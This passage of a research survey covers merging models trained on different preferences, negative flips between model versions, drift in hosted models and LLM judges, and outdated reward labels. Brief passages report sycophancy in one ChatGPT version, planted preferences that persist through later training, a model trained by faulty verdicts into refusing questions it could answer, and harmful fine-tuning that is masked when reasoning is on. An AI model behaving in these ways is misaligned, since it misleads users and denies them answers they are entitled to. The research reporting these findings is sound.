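The experiments support part of this plan by showing that averaging can combine policies trained on different rewards, which WARM does not show. However, the rewards for completeness and factuality conflict much less than an old preference and its reversal, because a good summary can be both complete and factual. The experiments also trained the policies in parallel, and averaging did not have to restore anything a policy had forgotten.

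### Restoring what an update removed

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could recover forgotten general abilities, rather than forgotten preferences. They used RLHF to train OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless. As its reward rose, it got worse at translation and reading comprehension. They then averaged the model's weights from before and after RLHF.

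For a given reward, simply averaging the old and new weights preserved more ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, penalties on parameter changes, LoRA and imitation of the old model's outputs. It also beat replay of pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when the replay sample was four times as large as the RLHF dataset. This is weak evidence about replay of preference data, because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a developer can easily store 5% of an old preference dataset.

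Different layers responded differently. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the general abilities. Their explanation is that early layers represent basic features of language, which both kinds of task need. This led to layer-wise averaging, where each block k has its own mixing weight:

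θ_k = (1 − a_k) × θ_k,before + a_k × θ_k,after

The developer fixes the average of the three weights, then searches for the combination with the highest reward. Using six or nine blocks instead of three gave slightly worse trade-offs, probably because the search overfitted to the reward.

Lin and colleagues recommend an averaging weight of 0.2. As their formula is written, this keeps only a fifth of the RLHF update. They applied this weight to two released chat models that other developers had trained with DPO.

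| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Reading comprehension | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 38.1 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 38.7 |

The gains are small, but they required no further training of the policy. They also suggest that the original DPO runs had moved the models further than was useful.

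According to a proposition in the paper, averaging two models in a simplified setting helps more when their tasks are similar, because the models can then contribute different features to the same decision. When the tasks have nothing in common, averaging improves neither. For preferences, this suggests that mixing an older model back in should help most when the old and new datasets reflect similar preferences, such as for good summaries of different topics. The proposition doesn't cover datasets with opposite preferences.

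### Three kinds of averaging in WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined noise reduction and retention in one procedure for policies. It begins with the KL penalty. Instead of a frozen reference model, WARP uses a moving average of the policy's own parameters, updated after every training step:

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) × θ_anchor + μ × θ_policy

With μ at 0.01, the starting model makes up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500, so the penalty is strict at first and loosens during training. In tests on Gemma 7B, the reward with a frozen anchor leveled off at −0.62 when β was 0.1 and at −0.46 when β was 0.01, while the moving-average anchor allowed it to rise further. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on training models to play games against themselves, cites similar benefits from moving-average anchors in several areas of reinforcement learning. However, such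 an anchor is weak protection against forgetting earlier datasets, because a few hundred steps into training on a new preference dataset, it would consist almost entirely of parameters from that run.

WARP then trains two policies that differ only in the order of their prompts, and merges them by spherical interpolation. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the two policies' changes from the starting model, and Ω the angle between them. With equal weights, the merged policy is

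θ = θ_start + [ sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω ] × (δ₁ + δ₂)

Spherical interpolation is meant to combine weight changes without shrinking the update. Ramé and colleagues found that the changes were nearly at right angles, so spherical interpolation multiplies each by about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. If the changes are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the plain average is (2, 2), which has a length of only 2.8. Spherical interpolation gives (2.8, 2.8), which keeps the original length of 4. It produced higher rewards than plain averaging, but also a slightly larger KL divergence.

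Spherical interpolation is a poor way to merge two updates that reverse each other. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) points out that a plain average of nearly opposite vectors is very short, and suggests spherical interpolation instead. But if the updates conflict because people's preferences changed, the short average is a fair summary of the disagreement. At an angle of 170 degrees, an equal-weight spherical merge multiplies each update by 5.7. The conflicting parts still cancel, and the small remainder is stretched to the length of the original updates, even though it points in neither of their directions. At exactly 180 degrees, the formula divides by zero.

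The last step moves the merged policy back toward the start:

θ_next = θ_start + η × (θ_merged − θ_start)

The paper usually sets η to 0.3, and θ_next becomes the starting point for the next round. After five rounds, the policy equals the original model plus 30% of each round's merged update. Later rounds don't scale down the earlier updates, although their own updates may partly cancel them.

The experiments ran five such rounds. Compared with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better), the policy scored 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. A single policy with the moving-average anchor scored 0.07, and Google's release, Gemma 7B 1.1, scored 0.08. The third-round policy also beat Google's release on all six ability benchmarks, including 66.8 to 55.6 on grade-school math. These gains required far more computation. Each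 round trained two policies, and the full process took 66,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for a standard run.

WARP merges models in repeated rounds, as a continual procedure would, but all five rounds used the same reward model. The experiments tested whether repeated merging improves a policy for one fixed set of preferences, and whether the policy stays close to its original model. Using a new preference dataset in each round would test whether the policy retains what it learned from earlier datasets, and would require few code changes.

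### Merging during training, and in released models

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) merges at every training step instead of once at the end. Each step combines the update that would raise the reward with the change that earlier supervised training made to the model. The two versions, OnDARE and OnTIES, adapt the existing merging methods DARE and TIES. DARE drops random entries from an update and scales up the rest. TIES drops small entries and, where two updates disagree in sign, keeps the sign with the larger total.

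In the published scores, OnDARE and OnTIES were each best on some benchmarks, while a plain linear average after training was best on others. The TIES rule would cause problems when a preference reverses. If the earlier training changed a parameter by +3 and training on the new data would change it by −1, the rule keeps the +3 and discards the correction.

Several developers report using merging to post-train released models. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes averaging models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings, at the reward-model, supervised and DPO stages. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 lists improved versions of WARM and WARP among its training methods. Cohere's report on Command A describes training separate experts in areas such as code and safety, then merging them. These merges reduce noise or combine skills within the development of one model,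 so they show that averaging is practical at scale, but not that it carries preferences from one year's model to the next.

### Choosing how much the old preferences count

When the two models come from different periods, the mixing weight a determines how much the older preferences count. Suppose the old reward model scores the six-step answer about the stain 2 points above the short one, and the new model scores it 1 point below. If the score gap changes linearly with a, an equal mix still scores the six-step answer half a point higher. The short answer scores higher only when a, the new model's weight, is above two-thirds.

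Averaging also applies the same a to every preference. Suppose the old model also gave 1 point for a warning, which people still want, and the update wrongly turned this into a penalty of half a point. The mix rewards warnings only if a is below two-thirds. No value of a both restores the reward for warnings and drops the six steps. Layer-wise weights would help only if the two preferences depended on different layers.

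Developers usually choose the weight by testing several values, so the choice depends on the test data. If 90% of the test comparisons are old, the best-scoring mix will probably give more weight to the old model, even if people's preferences have changed. Lin and colleagues choose their layer weights by maximizing the reward, which would favor the newest preferences if the reward model had learned only those. *Agentic-VLA* sets its weights automatically, giving most of the weight to the policies whose past tasks most resemble the new one. This is sensible for a new topic, but it can't detect that people have changed their minds about an old one, because the tasks are identical.

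Rame and colleagues argue that users should have a say in the trade-off, because one that engineers fix before training is less transparent and tends to reflect the designers' views. Mixing models after training would let each user choose the mixing weight. The researchers acknowledge that this could reinforce people's biases, and propose limiting users to mixes of policies that developers have already inspected. Mixing old and new models adds another difficulty, because a user who shifts the weight toward the old model to recover a favorite writing style also brings back any unsafe answers that the update had corrected.

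Changing the averaging coefficient a takes seconds and no training, so a developer can test many values before choosing one. The most useful test set would be a sample of old pairs that people have judged again under current instructions, with results scored separately for each kind of preference. If no value of a does well on every kind, the developer needs to retrain the model.

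## Comparing model versions answer by answer

An update can raise a model's average score and still spoil many answers that used to be right. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Average accuracy reflects only the difference between the two, as in this invented test of 1,000 prompts:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
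|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Old model wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, but 60 answers that were right are now wrong. The negative flip rate is 6% of all prompts, or 8.6% of the 700 that the old model got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the rate for image classifiers and divided by all examples. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divided by the examples that the old model got right. The choice matters most when the old model was weak. In one Mistral update that Sheng and Lu tested, the new version failed 248 of the 449 math problems that the old version had solved. That is 55% of the problems the old version had solved, but only about 5% of the 5,000-problem test.

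For a reward model, a negative flip is a preference pair that the old model ranked correctly and the new model ranks incorrectly. Average accuracies only bound the number of negative flips. In the earlier Reddit test, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on relationship posts from 74.4% to 69.7%. At least 4.7% of the relationship-post pairs must therefore be negative flips, and up to 30.3%, the new model's error rate, could be.

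### Flips that new data did not cause

Some answers flip even when the training data stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) extended the measure to language tasks. Fine-tuning the language model BERT again with a different random seed flipped 2.3% to 4.2% of answers on four tasks. On one of them, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but flipped 2.8% of answers.

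A developer who retrains a reward model from scratch should therefore also retrain the old version with a new seed and count the flips between the two runs of the old version. Only the flips beyond that number between the old and new versions are evidence about the new preference dataset.

Yan and colleagues also proposed a relative rate, which divides the observed flips by the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the table above, unrelated errors would flip 0.70 × 0.26 = 18.2% of prompts, so the observed 6% is about a third of that. To reduce flips, Yan and colleagues trained the new classifier to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. This cut the flip rate between two networks of the same design from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose by only 0.2 points.

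Guessing produces flips as well. Two models that pick at random between two answers will show a negative flip on a quarter of the pairs. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the share of chance flips as

(1 − old accuracy) × (1 − new accuracy) / (number of options − 1)

For the Reddit reward models, this gives 7.8% of pairs. The formula assumes that all of a model's errors come from random guesses, made independently in each version. It probably overstates chance flips for a reward model fine-tuned from the old one, because the new model inherits many of the old one's errors and some errors come from consistent biases, such as favoring long answers.

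### Backward-compatible weight interpolation

In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) used weight averaging to reduce negative flips. They assumed that the developer has kept all the old data. They fine-tuned the old model on the old and new data together, then interpolated linearly between the weights of the old and fine-tuned models, with α as the old model's share. They looked for a value of α that reduced flips but kept accuracy close to that of a target model trained afresh on all the data.

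The experiments used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify requests to a voice assistant, questions from bank customers, and news articles. The table shows accuracy, then the negative flip rate as a share of all test examples, for the experiments where the new data covered the same categories as the old.

| Model | Voice assistant | Banking | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 81.8%, – | 82.8%, – | 85.0%, – |
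| Trained afresh on all data | 83.4%, 3.3% | 86.2%, 3.0% | 88.0%, 3.4% |
| Old model fine-tuned on all data | 83.2%, 2.8% | 86.3%, 1.6% | 88.3%, 2.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 83.3%, 1.6% | 86.1%, 1.2% | 87.9%, 1.6% |
| Weight interpolation | 83.4%, 1.4% | 85.5%, 0.8% | 88.0%, 1.5% |

Starting training from the old model reduced flips, and interpolation roughly halved those that remained on two of the three datasets. Elastic weight consolidation did almost as well, but it requires another training run for each penalty strength, while a developer can test many values of the interpolation weight α after training once. Averaging 16 new models before mixing in the old one cut the flip rate on the voice-assistant dataset further, to 0.7%.

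Interpolation did not help when the new data added a fourth category of news. Its flip rate was 3.6%, compared with 3.5% for training afresh. The method also requires a new model that started from the old one. The model trained afresh ended up about three times as far from the old model as the one that started from it, and interpolating between it and the old model gave low accuracy.

These were small classifiers with fixed labels. Harmon and colleagues studied almost 30 combinations of language models and later training and found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting.

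### MUSCLE and its compatibility adapter

Interpolation isn't available when a developer replaces the base model with one of a different size or design. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2, after which developers have to train a new LoRA adapter for each task. They start from that new adapter and train it further into a compatibility adapter. For each token in the training text, the loss is

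- KL(new task model ‖ compatibility adapter), if the compatibility adapter predicts the correct token
- KL(old task model ‖ compatibility adapter), if it doesn't

The old model is therefore the teacher wherever the adapter is wrong, even if the old model was wrong too. Echterhoff and colleagues chose this because, they argue, repeating an old mistake is better than making a new one, since users may have learned to work around the old one.

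On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 hardly changed accuracy (72.7% to 72.9%) but flipped 10.3% of all answers from right to wrong. The compatibility adapter lowered the share of such flips to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It was also trained for longer than the adapter it was compared with. The ablations don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra training, because they all use the old model in some way.

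The benefit was largest when the old and new models were about equally accurate. When the much better Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, flips on HellaSwag rose from 3.1% to 3.3%. On grade-school math, imitating the very weak Phi 1 lowered the new model's accuracy from 30% to 27%.

Echterhoff and colleagues also report flip rates above 60% for some updates, but these come from summarization, where they counted any fall in ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, as a negative flip. On their multiple-choice and math tasks, the main updates flipped 2% to 12% of answers. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, 49% of summaries flipped even though the average ROUGE-1 score rose slightly. Equally good summaries in different words would produce about the same rate. A developer who counted every small fall in a reward score as a flip would have the same problem.

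### Predicting which answers will get worse

A developer who could predict negative flips could send risky requests to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested whether any signal available while the models are running can predict these flips. They used five updates within model families: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama-3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none used a separate reasoning phase. They reported a sixth update, Llama-2 to Llama-3, separately because the new model was much stronger.

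Some signals came from one model, such as its confidence, meaning the probability of its chosen option or the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote. Others compared the two versions. For example, likelihood drift is the average log-probability per token of the new model's answer under the new model, minus the average for the same answer under the old one. If these averages are −0.2 and −0.9, the drift is 0.7. The researchers also compared the models' whole next-token distributions and internal representations.

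The new model's confidence takes little compute to obtain, so a signal is useful only if it improves on predictions made from confidence alone. Sheng and Lu fitted one predictor to confidence alone and another to confidence plus each signal, then compared their AUROC on held-out examples. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Random guessing gives 0.5. The ranges below cover the five updates.

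| Benchmark | Formerly right answers that flipped | AUROC of confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.82 to 0.85 | – |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.65 to 0.74 | – |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 3–24% | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH (harder math) | 5–55% | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| HumanEval (code) | 10–25% | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
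| MBPP (code) | 10–14% | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

No signal was best across all tasks or all updates. Confidence was usually enough for multiple choice and simple math. Likelihood drift and the token-distribution signal helped most often on harder math and code, where a fluent, confident answer can still be wrong. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The HumanEval results are uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips.

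Sheng and Lu left the distance between the two models' answer distributions out of their main comparison because, on multiple choice, using it to predict flips is nearly circular. If the old answer was right and the new model picks a different option, the new answer has to be wrong, so the measure seemed to predict flips almost perfectly.

Guessing also explains much of the GPQA result. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 13.6% of all questions flipped from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues' formula gives 14.0% for guessing alone on four-option questions, so there may have been no real loss to predict.

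The signals also became less useful when Sheng and Lu stopped assuming that the old answer was right, which a deployed system can't check. On MMLU-Pro, the AUROC of confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because low confidence also occurs on questions that both models get wrong. They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model in three cases, choosing the signals after seeing the results. A cross-version signal caught 27% to 31% of the flips, but overall accuracy clearly rose in only one case, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model's errors on questions the new model had answered correctly cancelled out the repairs.

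The natural measure of a reward model's confidence is the gap between the scores it gives the two responses in a pair. The model's preference probably reverses most easily between versions when that gap is small. This study does not test that, and it covers complete model releases rather than updates to preference data.

### Hosted models that change

People who use a model through a company's servers can't merge or retrain it, and may not learn that it has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an early comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also measured how often a version changed its answer when asked again, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. Critics replied that the study partly confused format with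 ability. The June GPT-4 had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, and the automatic test counted such code as a failure even if the program was correct.

Answer format can change between versions. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. Such an answer may break an automated system, but it isn't evidence that the model has lost ability.

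Other changes are harder to attribute to format. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5's API results from August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviors such as sycophancy outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one, but by October helpful behaviors outweighed harmful ones by a similar ratio. Different teams ran the two tests, but ChatGPT-4o's results were roughly the same both times, so a difference in procedure is a less likely explanation.

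Asking for a dated snapshot doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a fixed GPT-4o snapshot to evaluate AI agents. A measure of coupling between the agents' preferences averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper infers that the model was silently updated, but eight exact zeros could also result from a fault in the experiment.

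Behavior can also change while the parameters stay the same. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a fixed model's bias halved between June and August while another held steady, and the model's use of reasoning before answering also changed. In his own experiments, Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked normal until that share reached 90%. Developers should therefore compare versions under every reasoning setting that users will have.

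### When a flip is a correction

Unlike the correctness of a math answer, judgments of quality depend on what people think. Studies of language models used as judges show how hard it is to interpret a case where the judge changes its verdict.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 placed 82% of the papers on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, placed only 12% there. Of the 22 papers that both versions reviewed, 15 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. Running either version again changed one verdict.

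Much of this change was a shift in the cutoff for acceptance. On 57 other papers, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. A reward model's scores can shift in the same way without changing which answer in any preference pair scores higher.

Human reviewers placed 31% of their reviews of the same papers on the accept side, so by their standard the old model was too generous and the new one too strict. Some of the 15 flips may therefore be corrections. But human reviewers aren't a firm standard, since one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of two others. Guo has registered tests against the conference's decisions, due on December 16, 2026.

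*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on research proposals. Reviewers had verified flaws in some of the proposals, which gives a firmer standard for comparing the versions' answers.

| Update | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Gap between sound and flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 37% | 1.88 → 3.17 |
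| Gemma 3 → 4 | 39% | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 59% | 0.73 → 0.24 |

The new Qwen and Gemma judges separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better, so many of their changed selections were probably improvements. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, and its changed selections mostly reflected a loss of information. Counting changed selections alone would not distinguish these cases. Developers also can't assume that newer judges are stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five updates it tested changed how severely models graded essays, but not in a consistent direction.

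None of these studies changes only the preference data. Harmon and colleagues count flips after several kinds of later training, but don't separate reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes closer. It applies further reinforcement learning to models already trained to favor cheese and America. When the later training used harmless prompts, the models still showed the cheese preference at least 90% of the time, while the pro-America preference ended anywhere from 19% to 89%. However, the later training didn't use a second preference dataset. The best available figure for training on a second dataset comes from Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, where harmlessness training cut relative accuracy on helpfulness from 66.1% to 55.4%, so at least 10.7% of those pairs must have flipped.

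Developers need fresh labels to find out whether flips like these are errors. Suppose an update flips 60 preference pairs and one person judges each pair again. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At that rate, the fresh labels would match the new model on about 16 of the 60 pairs even if nobody had changed their mind. Developers therefore need several judgments per pair, and should also relabel a sample of pairs that didn't flip, to measure ordinary disagreement.

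People comparing model versions also have to decide whose judgment to use as the standard. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a small study, found that more advanced models deviated further from the average moral judgments of US adults. This makes those models worse if the standard is average opinion, but may not if the standard is different.

Even with current labels, the negative flip rate doesn't count pairs that both reward models get wrong. For example, people may now prefer the one-sentence answer about the wine stain while both models still favor the six steps. A reward model that never changed would have a negative flip rate of zero and keep every outdated preference.

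## Judgments that go out of date in reward models

A fixed reward model can become wrong because the right label for a preference pair can change after people have judged it. The cause may be a new fact, a new standard of quality, such as a taste for shorter answers, or a new norm about which terms are acceptable or when a model should refuse.

| What changed | Prompt | Preferred at first | Preferred later |
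|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Which country has the most people? | "China" | "India", which passed China in 2023 |
| A standard of quality | How do I get red wine out of a white shirt? | Six steps, with a warning | One sentence, once labelers tire of long lists |
| A norm | How does monkeypox spread? | An answer that says "monkeypox" throughout | The same answer with "mpox", the name the World Health Organization has recommended since November 2022 |

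The change in population and the new name for the disease are real, but the labels are hypothetical. Changes in norms about refusal can also reverse labels. If labelers are instructed one year to prefer a refusal when a user asks how to pick a lock, and the next year to prefer a helpful answer, the same pair of responses will get opposite labels.

Facts are the easiest to check because a developer can look up India's population, for example, without asking a labeler. To find out whether people still like six-step answers, the developer has to ask them. For a norm, the developer also has to decide whose norm counts.

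### Model judges and outdated facts

There is little direct evidence on outdated reward models. No one seems to have published a test of ordinary reward models on pairs whose correct label changed at a known date. The closest tests use language models prompted to act as judges.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. The test used the technical documents that define internet standards, because their publisher records when a new document replaces an old one. Each of the 48 answers cited a replaced document. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the old document and its replacement, but no statement that one replaced the other.

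When given a correct line from the publisher's record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed those outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
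| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with an incomplete record than with none. Warning them that the record might omit replacements restored most of the lost performance for every judge except Gemma. The warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 documents that were still valid, compared with none when it had the record without the warning.

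*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the opposite failure. Judges tended to rely on what they had learned in training when the reference answer they were given contradicted it. The problem almost disappeared when the reference agreed with their training. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge will use the current facts they supply, or that it will look beyond an incomplete list. Shah and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the task and on how the information is presented.

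Outdated labels can also make an up-to-date reward model score poorly. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in five factuality benchmarks had outdated answers by July 2025. Two of the newer language models it tested were especially likely to lose points for correct answers. A developer who validated versions of a reward model on such labels would tend to choose the one with older facts.

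A few wrong verdicts can affect a whole category of answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges' verdicts as rewards to train a model to answer questions. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused 98% of new questions of that kind. Changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%. When the researchers blocked the model from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of the capitals right, so it still had the knowledge. A reward model that rejected newly correct answers on one topic could plausibly cause the same damage, though the wrong verdicts in this study were not caused by age.

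### Changing standards and unstable moral judgments

The best evidence on standards of quality comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for a winner, a tie or both being bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

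For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The trend also appeared among voters who returned over at least a month, so new voters can't explain all of it. (The data identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.)

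However, the ranking held steady in 2024, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner. This is reassuring for developers of Bradley-Terry reward models, which learn only from which answer wins. Drift is a greater concern when training on absolute ratings, such as thumbs up or down, because the same rating meant something different a year later. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that most of this drift disappears if each model's ratings are adjusted by the average change in the same month for pairs of other unchanged models.

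The stable ranking is of models, and users wrote new prompts each time, so the votes don't show whether people would still choose the same answer from an old pair. People could also grow to dislike long lists without changing the ranking, if both models wrote them equally often.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change their moral judgments when asked the same questions again. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and 404 of them completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

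Simple models trained on the participants' choices were less accurate for the least stable people, and their errors for these people grew over time. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow the first kind of change if it reflects a considered judgment, but not changes caused by tiredness or inattention. Two weeks is too short for a society's norms to change much, so the study is mainly useful for showing how many labels can change without any lasting shift.

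### Evidence from outdated language models

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it may contain outdated facts before anyone labels a preference pair. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as new chief executives and heads of government. They looked for cases where a model favored the older name by default but could produce the newer one when the question included a date.

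Among the facts that a model could recover, 4% to 10% fit this description. Putting a date before the question made the model give the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases. Copying the model's internal activations at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. So an outdated answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the newer fact.

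If reward models have the same conflict, adding the date to the prompt might correct some of their scores without retraining. The study did not test this, and it found no reliable way to detect the conflicts automatically (AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance).

A model's knowledge can be weak even for facts that date from well before its training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy declined gradually for more recent medical guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The effect of time also varies by topic. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, found that BBC news became harder for models to predict over time, while Wikipedia text did not. About 98% of the Wikipedia text they sampled was historical. A developer looking for outdated judgments should therefore probably start with prompts about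 current events.

Using preference pairs to correct old facts can backfire. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) first trained models on text containing new facts, then on preference pairs, most of which differed only in style. Ordinary DPO lowered the models' probability for the new facts, and their score on a test of which fact held at a given time fell to 0.738. With a version of the loss that corrects for style, the score was 0.982.

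### Non-stationary DPO

If every pair has a date, a developer can give older pairs less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards can change over time, and derive a loss called non-stationary DPO:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − 1 − t) log σ(m)

Here m is a pair's ordinary DPO margin, t is the time step when someone labeled it, T is the present, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a pair from the latest training step has a weight of 1, a pair 14 steps older has about 0.49, and a pair 99 steps older has about 0.006.

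Suppose all the labels reverse at step 81 of 100, with equal numbers of pairs at each step. The new labels make up 20% of the pairs, but with γ at 0.95 they have about 65% of the total weight, so the policy learns the new preference. With ordinary DPO, the old labels have 80% of the weight, so the policy learns the old preference.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B and tested how often the implicit reward agreed with the newest labels.

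| Constructed shift | Ordinary DPO compared with non-stationary DPO |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions move gradually from the US to Germany, Japan or Brazil | About 55% accuracy, against more than 60% |
| Labels switch suddenly from one reward model to another | Up to 20 points worse when most labels reverse late |
| Labels move gradually from a helpfulness score to a safety score | More than 10 points worse |

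The two methods did about equally well when no more than 70% of the labels in the sudden switch differed between the old and new reward models. Adding the time step to each prompt did not noticeably help ordinary DPO. Dates did help in Hossain and colleagues' study, perhaps because their models had seen real dates in training text, while an arbitrary step number has no such associations.

For a simplified class of policies, Son and colleagues also prove a bound on the policy's expected shortfall in reward that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs. For standard methods with fixed preferences, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data when preferences drift, and 4 times as much when they don't.

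The researchers simulated all of these shifts, either by interpolating between countries or by switching reward models. In the helpfulness-to-safety experiments with a sudden switch, they set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. When they used reward models as labelers, they also assigned prompts to time steps at random, so recent data covered much the same topics as old data.

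If an important topic appears only in old data, discounting data by age would weaken preferences that people still hold, such as a preference for answers that warn users to test a stain remover first. A developer could instead discount only the topics where new labels disagree with old ones, although this requires some relabeling.

### ProgressGym's nine centuries

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated much larger changes in values. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, 38 gigabytes in all. Each century's model then supplied preference labels in place of people from that time.

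The framework has three tasks. In PG-Follow, a policy must match the values of the current century. In PG-Predict, it must come close to those of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the model that stands in for people also trains on the policy's answers, and the score measures how far that model's values move toward those of later centuries. To compare values, the researchers ask each model 5,104 moral questions and reduce its answers to 19 numbers. They then add up the similarities over the centuries.

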